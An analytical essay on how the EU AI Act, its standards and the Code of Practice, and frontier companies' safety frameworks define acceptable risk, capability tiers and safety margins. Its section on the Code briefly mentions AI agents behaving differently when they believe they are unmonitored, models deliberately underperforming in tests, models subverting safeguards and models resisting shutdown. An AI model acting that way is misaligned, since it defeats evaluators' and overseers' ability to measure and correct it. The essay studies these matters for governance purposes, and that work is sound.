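High-risk systems are therefore only partly assessed against an external benchmark. That benchmark covers the methods and measures providers use to manage risk, and the duty to reduce risk gives it some force. But the AI rules leave the acceptable level of risk to the provider more than the medical device rules do, because they lack both the benefit test and the product standards that narrow a device manufacturer's choice. An AI system that is also a medical device must comply with device law too, but the only comparable constraint on recruitment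 software is discrimination law.

### Could a standard set the number?

The Commission's request leaves some room for standards to set numbers. It allows standards for specific sectors and uses and, where justified, calls for tools that measure the accuracy of certain systems against "suitably defined levels". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, doubt that this will lead to much. They expect the standards to support correct procedure but leave value judgements to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the Act.

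Their example is an app that detects melanoma with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. If 200 people in a population of 100,000 have melanoma, an app that always answers "no melanoma" is 99.8% accurate but misses every case. A developer has to choose a better measure, decide how to balance it against others, find representative test data and set a pass mark. Each choice involves a view about which errors matter and for whom. An app that catches more melanomas usually also sends more healthy people for a biopsy, and testing cannot determine how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable for each additional melanoma detected. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that scientists have no general consensus on such thresholds, and that the range of AI uses would make a common list extremely complex. They also do not expect the technical reports being prepared on computer vision and language tasks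 to settle the question.

Aviation shows that a numerical limit on risk can be set by someone other than the developer. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, describe how aviation certification begins with the importance of each function. A safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 per hour, or about once in a billion hours. They propose the same division of labour for AI. A public authority would fix the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions of use, so a developer could no longer adjust the limit to suit the result. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, without access to its inner workings.

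The proposal separates the value judgement from the measurement and gives the judgement to someone with a public mandate. It works best where failure is clearly defined. Levy and Perl demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, and their method measures how often small random changes to an input make a model go wrong. That method could miss unfair ranking, because Company B's software could give stable results and still put group B at a disadvantage every time. An authority would first have to decide what counts as a failure, which is the disputed question about fairness in another form. For physical hazards, though, leaving a number out of the AI rules seems to have been more a choice than a necessity.

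### Who should settle questions of value

Some critics would not want a standards body to set the number even if it could. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), argued that the real rule-making under the Act would take place in standardisation. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights, and civil society groups often lack the money and expertise to take part. The European Parliament, which passed the Act, has no binding veto over the standards. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), argued that writing AI standards raises hard normative questions, such as which concept of fairness a system should satisfy, and that technical expertise gives nobody the authority to answer them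 for the public.

The process in JTC 21 supports part of this criticism. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. In response, the European Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also acknowledged that it held no official statistics and that the membership list does not show members' employers. Outsiders therefore cannot check either claim. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that drafts the risk management standard. Consumer and trade union organisations take part with EU funding, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer body ANEC with contributing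 to EN 18286 from the start.

Defenders of the system reply that the standards bodies work under public control. The Commission requests the standards, follows the drafting and decides whether to cite the result. By the time of its reply, seven of its officials had registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, as a basis for the quality management duty because the standard uses a different concept of risk. After citation, a member state or the Parliament can formally object to a standard, but the Commission decides whether to keep it.

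The Court of Justice provides a further check. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, which allows it to interpret them, and it stressed the European Commission's duty to monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. The Commission reads that judgment narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal, so the public has no comparable claim to drafts, minutes or the names of the experts' employers. People can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but the law guarantees them access only to the finished text, after the important choices have been made.

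The European Ombudsman's inquiry ended with a decision on 25 November 2026 that found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But two days later, the Ombudsman announced a request for the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

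These controls address much of the worry that private bodies could write rules that contradict the Act. They do less to settle what risk is acceptable, because Article 9 sets no level that the Commission could enforce when it assesses a standard against that article, or that a court could enforce when it interprets the standard. The draft largely avoids the overreach that critics feared because it leaves the hard questions to providers. But providers have even less of a public mandate than standards bodies, and they have a financial interest in the answers.

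To limit that discretion, Laux and colleagues proposed "ethical disclosure by default", under which standards would require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting so that people who use a system or are affected by its decisions could judge the provider's choices. The draft standard meets part of this proposal by requiring criteria and a file of records. But Article 9 does not require the provider to publish that file, nor does it give an applicant rejected by company B's software the right to learn that the company considered a three-point gap acceptable.

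## The Code of Practice: how a provider sets and applies its own criteria

Suppose company A trains the language model behind company B's recruitment software, and the model has systemic risk. Article 55 of the EU AI Act then requires company A to evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, "assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Article 9 requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable, but Article 55 does not use the word "acceptable", and Article 55(1) sets no such standard for when mitigation is sufficient.

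The article doesn't state how much mitigation the second duty requires. Read literally, the duty would allow company A to reduce a risk a little and stop, but that reading is hard to defend, because a duty to mitigate the risk of a chemical attack would be pointless if a token measure satisfied it. Recital 114 of the EU AI Act adds only that providers should assess and mitigate risks continuously, for example through risk-management policies. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty.

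The acceptance test comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and name Meta as the prominent holdout. Under Article 55(2), a provider that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It must still assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the Act does not require it to write acceptance criteria.

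Signing the Code doesn't prove that company A complies either. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories recognised that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and Henry Papadatos, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), both wrote that signatories would benefit from a presumption of conformity, but the recitals to the 2026 amendment have since ruled that out.

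### Writing the criteria down

A signatory starts by describing and justifying its acceptance criteria in its Framework, as Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires. It must also outline the safeguards it would need at each systemic risk tier and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the signatory must state its assumptions. It must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed.

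The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, notes that the final Code cut back the detail on what Frameworks should contain and relies more on general principles. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to supply the missing detail with a template of example language and blanks for the company to fill in.

Before placing a model on the market, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and determines whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. As part of the analysis, the company must estimate how probable and how severe the harm is, but it can choose the format, for example a label such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities set against a range of damage in euros.

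Measure 4.1 governs the third step. For each systemic risk, the company defines tiers that meet three conditions:

- The tiers describe what the model can do, for example the share of hacking tasks it completes. The company may add other metrics, such as the model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or estimates of risk.
- The company can measure them. "Substantial help to attackers" would not qualify unless a test came with it.
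- The model has not yet reached at least one of them. When a model passes the top tier, the company has to write a new one, so there is always another line ahead.

If tiers do not suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, but not for the four risks the Code singles out. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

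A tier measures capability, so the company's justification has to connect the tier to whether the risk is acceptable. If company A draws a line at half of a set of hacking tasks, it must explain why a model below that line leaves the cyber risk acceptable, perhaps because the attackers it worries about can already do what such a model does. The explanation has to include a view on how much extra harm society should tolerate, and the Code gives no guidance on that. Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, but doesn't define "acceptable". Levy and Perl complain that no major AI framework has specified acceptable risk in measurable terms. The Code partly addresses this complaint by requiring a measurable tier, but it doesn't fix where the tier should be.

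Capability tiers also fit some risks better than others. Whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent depends largely on what it knows and can do. Loss of control depends at least as much on the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, because a very capable model that reliably accepts being shut down may be safer than a weaker one that resists. The Code requires tiers to include capabilities but makes propensities optional. One practical reason is that propensities are hard to measure. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that AI agents can follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise.

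The company must also decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, but the Code, like Article 9, gives no method for doing so. A model might stay just below its tiers for both cyberattacks and autonomous operation, yet an attacker who needs both capabilities could still get more from it than one would expect from either result alone.

### The safety margin and the decision to proceed

The company may not simply compare a test result with a tier. It has to include a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

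1. The sources of the risk can change. A model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance when someone gives it better tools.
2. The assessment can be wrong. Testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do, which the Code calls under-elicitation. The company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
3. Safeguards can fail. Users may get around them, someone may switch them off, or the model itself may subvert them.

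The Code sets no minimum margin and gives no formula for one. One of its recitals recognises the "important role" of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. This supports wide margins for poorly understood risks, but a recital is a weak basis for insisting on a particular width.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Code thus makes explicit the duty to stop that Article 9 only implies, and the duty covers development as well as sale.

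If the risks are not acceptable, the company must make them acceptable before it proceeds. Where necessary, it must hold the model back, restrict who can use it, or withdraw or recall a model already on sale. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance decision. The same duties apply if the risks are acceptable now but the company can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be.

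Reaching a tier does not by itself mean that a risk is unacceptable. Papadatos describes the tiers as decisions about which levels of capability would be unacceptable, but the Code is looser. The Framework lists the safeguards needed at each tier, so a company can treat a tier as the point where it needs stronger safeguards and release the model once they are in place.

The Code is weaker than Article 9 in one respect, because Measure 4.1 does not require providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. If company A could cheaply halve a cyber risk that already meets its criteria, the acceptance test would not require it to do so. The AI Office might still argue that Article 55 requires the reduction, because that article requires providers to mitigate risks and makes no exception for acceptable ones.

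### Where the company's discretion begins

| Matter | What the Code fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The four specified risks always count | Which further risks its analysis identifies as systemic |
| Tiers | Based on capabilities, measurable, at least one not yet reached | The test, the number of tiers and where each line lies |
| Evaluations | At least state-of-the-art methods | Which of those methods |
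| Safety margin | It must take account of three kinds of uncertainty | How wide it is |
| Justification | The company must give one | How much risk it defends as acceptable |
| Decision | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Which safeguards make them so |

The requirements in the fixed column constrain the provider, particularly on methods. "State of the art" is more demanding in the Code than in the Commission's request for standards on high-risk systems. The Commission's glossary for the Code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice". Company A may therefore have to adopt an advance in testing while it is still new, whereas company B can wait until practitioners accept it.

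The Code also limits how a company may run its tests. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario would, and give the model the kind of tools it is likely to have in use. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Under the Code, 20 business days or more is appropriate for most evaluations. A company that reports a low score after testing a model for an afternoon without such tools has therefore broken its commitments, even if its risk tiers are reasonable. A company applying Measure 4.1 can normally also draw on results from independent outside evaluators.

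The provider decides what the results mean. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Code lets providers select measures they consider "appropriate" or state of the art, as long as they justify them. The researchers argue that this helps the rules adapt but also invites different interpretations and makes enforcement harder. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This definition rules out a margin chosen purely to meet a launch date, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a five-point margin is enough.

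### A cyber tier at 50%

Suppose company A's Framework sets a cyber tier at 50% on 400 hacking tasks. Below 50%, the company treats the cyber risk as acceptable with its ordinary safeguards. At 50% or above, it will release a model only with stronger safeguards, such as restricting the riskiest functions to vetted users. Its new model completes 152 tasks, or 38%.

With a safety margin of 5 points, company A compares 43% with the tier and releases the model as planned. With a margin of 15 points, it compares 53% with the tier and has to stop and add safeguards. Given the same model, test and tier, the company can release as planned only if its margin is below 12 points.

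Moving the tier has a similar effect:

| Tier | Margin of 5 points (43%) | Margin of 15 points (53%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Stronger safeguards needed | Stronger safeguards needed |
| 50% | Release as planned | Stronger safeguards needed |
| 60% | Release as planned | Release as planned |

Some margins are easier to defend than others. If the 400 tasks are a random sample of the hacking tasks that matter, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 43% because of chance alone. Sampling error therefore takes up nearly all of the 5-point margin, leaving almost no room for weak elicitation or later improvements. With only 100 tasks, the sampling error would be almost 10 points, well over the margin. An official who knew the size of the test could challenge the narrow margin without taking a view on how much cyber risk society should accept.

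Company A might build the wider margin from three allowances of 5 points each. The first covers sampling error. The second is included because outside testers with better tools got a score 5 points higher from the previous model than company A did. The third covers improvements after release. The allowances add up to 15 points. But an engineer could instead combine them with the usual formula for independent errors, the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives only 8.7 points. The adjusted score would then be 46.7%, and the model could go on sale.

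The sum is the better choice here because the formula assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. Weak elicitation and later improvements nearly always mean that the true capability is higher than the measured one. However, the formula looks credible in a report, and the Code does not rule it out.

Even with the narrow margin, company A may not be free to proceed. Suppose that better prompts and tools raised the previous model's score by two points a month after release. At that rate, the new model would reach 50% in six months. Company A can foresee this, and Measure 4.2 requires it to act if the risk will "soon" be unacceptable. Company A is also the first to decide whether six months counts as soon.

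A margin in percentage points doesn't account well for safeguards that fail. Adding a filter that blocks malicious requests doesn't lower the model's score on hacking tasks if testers run those tasks without it. Once company A treats the tier as reached, its case for release depends on how well the filter works, and it needs a second margin in a different unit. A filter that stops 99% of malicious requests in testing lets through ten out of a thousand, and a determined attacker will try more than once. The more a company's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the Code requires the company to test it, including against people trying to break it. But no rule sets the share of attacks the safeguard must stop.

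### Comparison with an earlier model

Appendix 2 of the Code offers a shortcut for models that are no more dangerous than an existing "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have been through the full process, with an acceptable result and a Model Report that the AI Office has received. The company must also know the reference model well enough, which the Code assumes for the company's own models, and have no reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

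The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three further conditions. First, the company must foresee no materially different way in which the harm could happen. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible error, on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. Third, the company must know of no other difference, for instance in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The company must allow for uncertainty in these comparisons with a "sufficiently wide" safety margin.

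If company A later trains a smaller, cheaper version of its model that completes 35% of the hacking tasks, it can probably use the shortcut for cyber risk. If the smaller version is better at persuading people, company A cannot use the shortcut for manipulation risk. Where the shortcut applies, company A no longer needs independent outside evaluators for that risk and does not have to give them free access after release. If the model is similarly safe for every systemic risk, company A also no longer has to make the regular six-monthly update to its Model Report.

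Comparing a new model with a reference model saves effort where another full round of tests would reveal little. It also replaces the question of whether a risk is acceptable with the easier question of whether it has grown. The result is only as reliable as the earlier judgement on the reference model, and for models released before July 2025 nobody may have made that judgement under the Code. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most advanced models of that time. A new frontier model in late 2026 is far too capable to compare with them, so the exemption for older models now mainly helps providers of weaker models.

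A series of small capability increases is a bigger concern at the frontier. A company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. If each release became the reference for the next, ten increases of one point could take a model from 38% to 48% on company A's test with no outside evaluation of cyber risk. The appendix does not clearly forbid this, but it does require that the company have no reasonable grounds to doubt the reference model. This condition would become harder to meet as the scores approached the tier.

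If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to carry out everything it had skipped. The dependent model can stay on the market in the meantime, unless the company concludes that its risks are no longer acceptable.

### Can a company move its own line?

CSET argues that the main benefit of the tiers is that providers define the criteria beforehand. Providers still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they cannot adjust their tolerance when a release is due. Papadatos makes the same argument. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) likewise argue that the Code adds predefined thresholds to the safety policies that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already had.

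The argument for setting criteria in advance is sound but limited. A team with a finished model, a launch date and a competitor a week ahead will find reasons to treat 52% as close enough to a threshold of 50%. Those reasons are harder to accept if the threshold was set a year earlier. A company that has to explain its criteria before it knows which product they will delay also has less reason to loosen them.

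However, a company can rewrite its Framework. If company A's next model scores 55%, the company could raise the tier to 60% and declare the risk acceptable. A company's risk tolerance can also change without a rewrite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that one company's framework (2025) made its risk tolerance depend on what other companies do.

Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, a company must record every update to its Framework in a changelog that explains how and why the Framework has changed, with a version number and a date. Under Measure 1.4, it must give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of the company's final approval. The new tier needs a justification just as the old one did, and the Framework must remain at least state of the art. The company must also review the Framework at least every 12 months after placing its model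 on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works. The review must record any occasion on which the company failed to follow its own rules.

Company A can still raise the tier under these duties. A ban on changes would be a mistake, because test questions can leak into training data and inflate the scores, or experience may show that a model scoring 50% gives attackers little real help. But company A would have to explain in writing to the regulator, which has been able to impose fines since August 2026, why it raised the tier from 50% to 60% in the month its model scored 55%. The public might see much less, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

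The timing is also less strict than CSET and Papadatos suggest. A company must approve its first Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of its model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. By then it will usually have run many of its tests, so it may know the results before it sets its criteria. For updates, Measure 1.3 sets no waiting period between approving a new tier and releasing a model under it, and the five days for notifying the AI Office start only after approval. Article 9 is stricter because it requires thresholds to be set before testing.

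The safety margin is even easier to adjust. The company has to explain in its Framework how it will use its tiers, which arguably includes the margin, but the Code expressly calls for details of the margin only in the Model Report, at the time of release. Company A could leave the 50% tier unchanged, see a score of 38% and then choose a margin of 10 points. If the Framework had never specified a width, no changelog entry would record that choice. The AI Office would have to compare the Model Report with the previous model's to notice that the margin had been 15 points before.

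## The criteria that frontier AI companies have adopted

Company A's cyber tier, set at solving half of 400 hacking tasks, is more exact than the thresholds most real companies have published. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describe in words the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. None of the three gives the test score at which a model reaches a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

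### Who has signed the Code

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. TechInformed reported that xAI described the rest of the Code as "overreach".

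Meta has not signed any part of the Code. According to Euronews (2025), it claimed that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path on AI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also not on the list of signatories.

The number of signatories has changed several times. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September, eight of them had left and one new company had joined. The departures matter little for frontier risk because none of the eight is a well-known model developer. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so many of the remaining signatories may never have to apply it.

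### One company, two policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two safety policies, one voluntary and one written for regulators. Anthropic's voluntary policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy, now in version 3.4 of 8 July 2026. Its policy for regulators is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presented shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. The framework has tiers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and also covers sabotage by AI and loss of control.

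OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 as the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. It also addresses the Californian law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind still has a single document, version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI tentatively welcomed the single document and saw no need for the other two companies to keep separate ones. Separate documents make it harder to tell which promises a company has to keep, because a signatory of the Code must follow its Framework but can change a voluntary policy without breaking any commitment under the Code.

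### Biological weapons

All three companies ask who could build a weapon with the model's help, but they have different people and different weapons in mind.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The second concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

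OpenAI has three tiers. At Tier 1, a model offers little more help than a search engine, or gives minor help to experts. At Tier 2, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. At Tier 3, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment.

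Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the critical level if the help it gives people with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale". The April 2026 version added a lower level for attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. The GovAI reviewer praised the earlier warning this provides but objected that the framework does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. A model that makes an attack with 500 deaths more likely could fall under either level, depending on what the company means by "severe".

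Suppose a model helps a biology student grow a known pathogen but cannot help the student spread it. The model may have reached OpenAI's Tier 2, which is about creating the threat, but probably not Anthropic's first threshold, which also covers using the weapon. OpenAI's threshold is therefore lower in this case, but its policy is not necessarily stricter, because strictness also depends heavily on what the company does once a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving a known set of protections, including filters at least as robust as its first ones. In its public summary, OpenAI promises measures suited to the model's capability but does not assign particular safeguards to each tier.

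The companies also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is a safeguard because if each company compared its new model with last year's, every model would add only a little risk, and none might ever reach the threshold.

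### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's lowest cyber tier covers both material technical help with known methods of attack and help that is no better than public resources. At Tier 2, a model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". At Tier 3, a model with tools can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

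OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable, and the Code requires them to be. But company A could not tell from the wording alone where its model belongs. A score of 38% might mean that the model solves the easier exercises and fails on any defended network, or that it can already break into many real systems. To deal with this, OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, though the public summary does not include them. It then considers other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model, and makes a "holistic judgment".

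Google DeepMind has one critical cyber level, which again depends on additional expected harm at severe scale. Additional harm is closer to what society cares about than a score on hacking tasks, but it is harder to measure. A laboratory can test whether a model breaks into a server, but to estimate the additional harm it would also need to know how many attackers would use the model, whom they would attack and how quickly defenders would respond.

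Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. The company reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats, and puts its cyber tiers in the compliance framework.

| | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological line | Help for people with basic training; replacing top specialists | Help for novices; new threats or full automation | Added expected harm at severe scale, with a lower level for significant harm |
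| Cyber line | None in this policy | Three tiers, up to autonomous attacks on hardened systems | Added expected harm at severe scale |
| Test score for either line | None | None in the public summary | None |
| Safety margin | No figure | "Appropriate", no figure | Early alerts, no figure |
| Effect of rivals' models | Can form part of the case for proceeding, under extra conditions | No clause here, but one in the Preparedness Framework | Can count towards accepting the risk |

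Microsoft's threshold for biological weapons is also qualitative. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks whether a model gives "significant capability uplift" to someone trying to develop and deploy them.

xAI's earlier policies put more weight on whether a model refuses dangerous requests. In December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) described the company's most basic safeguard as training and instructing public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. Its August 2025 policy had even set a number, under which a model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries.

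Such a number is easy to check, but it measures the safeguard rather than the danger the safeguard is meant to prevent. If a model answers 5% of the requests it should refuse, someone who makes twenty independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A low rate also offers no protection if someone steals the model and removes its refusals.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, takes its risk categories from the Code, so the Code has influenced at least the structure of the policy. Critics remain dissatisfied. WIRED reported on a letter whose authors accuse xAI of falling behind the industry in publishing detailed plans against the use of its models in cyberattacks.

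### What happens once a model crosses a line

None of the three main documents names a biological or cyber capability that would rule out release regardless of the safeguards. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the documents call for more safeguards and another assessment.

Google DeepMind sets out the logic most clearly. If a model reaches none of the levels, its risk is acceptable. If it reaches one for misuse, the company may still release it once safeguards have reduced the remaining risk "to an acceptable level" and the model is secure enough against theft. This is circular, because the company uses the word "acceptable" to explain when a risk is acceptable. It lists factors to consider, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have attempted similar misuse, but it doesn't weight them and acknowledges that some of the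 analysis is subjective.

For misuse, Google DeepMind requires the safeguards before external release, but not for internal use or further development. Measure 4.2 of the Code also covers development. The two positions are compatible if outsiders cannot do harm with a model they cannot access, which makes protection against theft especially important. For risks from the model's own behaviour, the company also assesses high-risk internal use.

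OpenAI likewise does not release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further measures reduce the risk to those levels. Its public summary does not specify the levels, though the company documents a justification for each decision.

Anthropic recommends that, at the first biological threshold, every AI developer should have a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This test is more informative than "acceptable", although "significantly" still needs a value. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation itself but does not guarantee that it will.

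Anthropic also promises to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, a comparison that the legislators left out of Article 9. Google DeepMind allows a similar argument when it considers whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company can count large and varied benefits in such a comparison, including its own safety research, but the people exposed to an attack have no say in it.

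### Numbers and margins

The clearest figures in OpenAI's framework define which harms are serious enough to count, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. They set no limit on how likely such an incident may be. A model with a 10% chance of causing 60 deaths and one with a one-in-a-million chance would both fall within the definition, even though the first is far more dangerous.

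Even this limited figure shows how much the companies differ on severity. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for harms such as the destabilisation of global systems, and its threshold for new biological weapons refers to a pandemic that killed millions. An attack that killed 100 people would count as severe for OpenAI but would be far below that threshold. The voluntary and legal documents have different purposes, which explains part of the gap.

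Anthropic does give figures for another risk, the automation of AI research. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for models to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another is for AI progress to run at double its expected rate, probably because of automation. The company revised the threshold in April and July 2026, and admits that it has been difficult to make measurable.

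The margins have become vaguer over time. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy specified a sixfold buffer as part of its testing method. The company then replaced it with more general requirements, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a fair description of the science, but uncertainty about the right size is also a reason to choose a large buffer.

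OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. Applied consistently, this second practice would be stricter than a fixed margin of a few points, since doubt alone would trigger safeguards. But OpenAI presents it as an example of what it has done in the past and does not promise to do it every time.

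Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which a model is meant to reach before it reaches a critical level. If a model reaches the alert threshold but the company finds that it is still far from the critical level and that its risk is acceptable, the company may move the threshold. An outsider who sees only the new threshold cannot tell whether the company corrected a bad test or relaxed its standard.

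### When a rival releases a riskier model

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The clause is in the Preparedness Framework but not in the 2026 document for regulators, though OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. The public summary does not tie particular safeguards to each tier, so an outsider might not notice if OpenAI weakened one in response to a competitor's release.

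Google DeepMind considers competitors' models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected. To determine when an assessment begins, it measures capability against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. It judges acceptability against a world that includes competitors' models, so the outcome can change as those models change.

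Anthropic's position changed the most. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

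The policy now contains promises for three situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can largely automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, delaying development if necessary. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay development.

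These promises can raise safety as well as lower it. The problem is that they don't cover a situation in which at least one competitor is careless and nobody has a clear lead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but does not commit to pausing.

The argument from rivals' models is partly sound, because a model that gives attackers only information they can already get elsewhere does little additional damage. But it causes problems when every developer uses it. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1%, and the first poorly protected model raises it to 3%. Each later model of the same ability adds only 0.2 percentage points, because attackers already have one that works. After four more releases the chance is 3.8%, yet only the first developer had to justify a large increase. Withdrawing any one of the five models would then barely reduce the risk, so each developer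 could keep claiming that its own model makes little difference.

Anthropic partly addresses this problem with procedural requirements. If it relies on such an argument while industry-wide risk is high, it must analyse its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead and report what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Google DeepMind treats the comparison as an ordinary factor in its assessment.

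GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments Anthropic would not keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A signatory of the Code has to justify the risk as well as be honest about its constraints.

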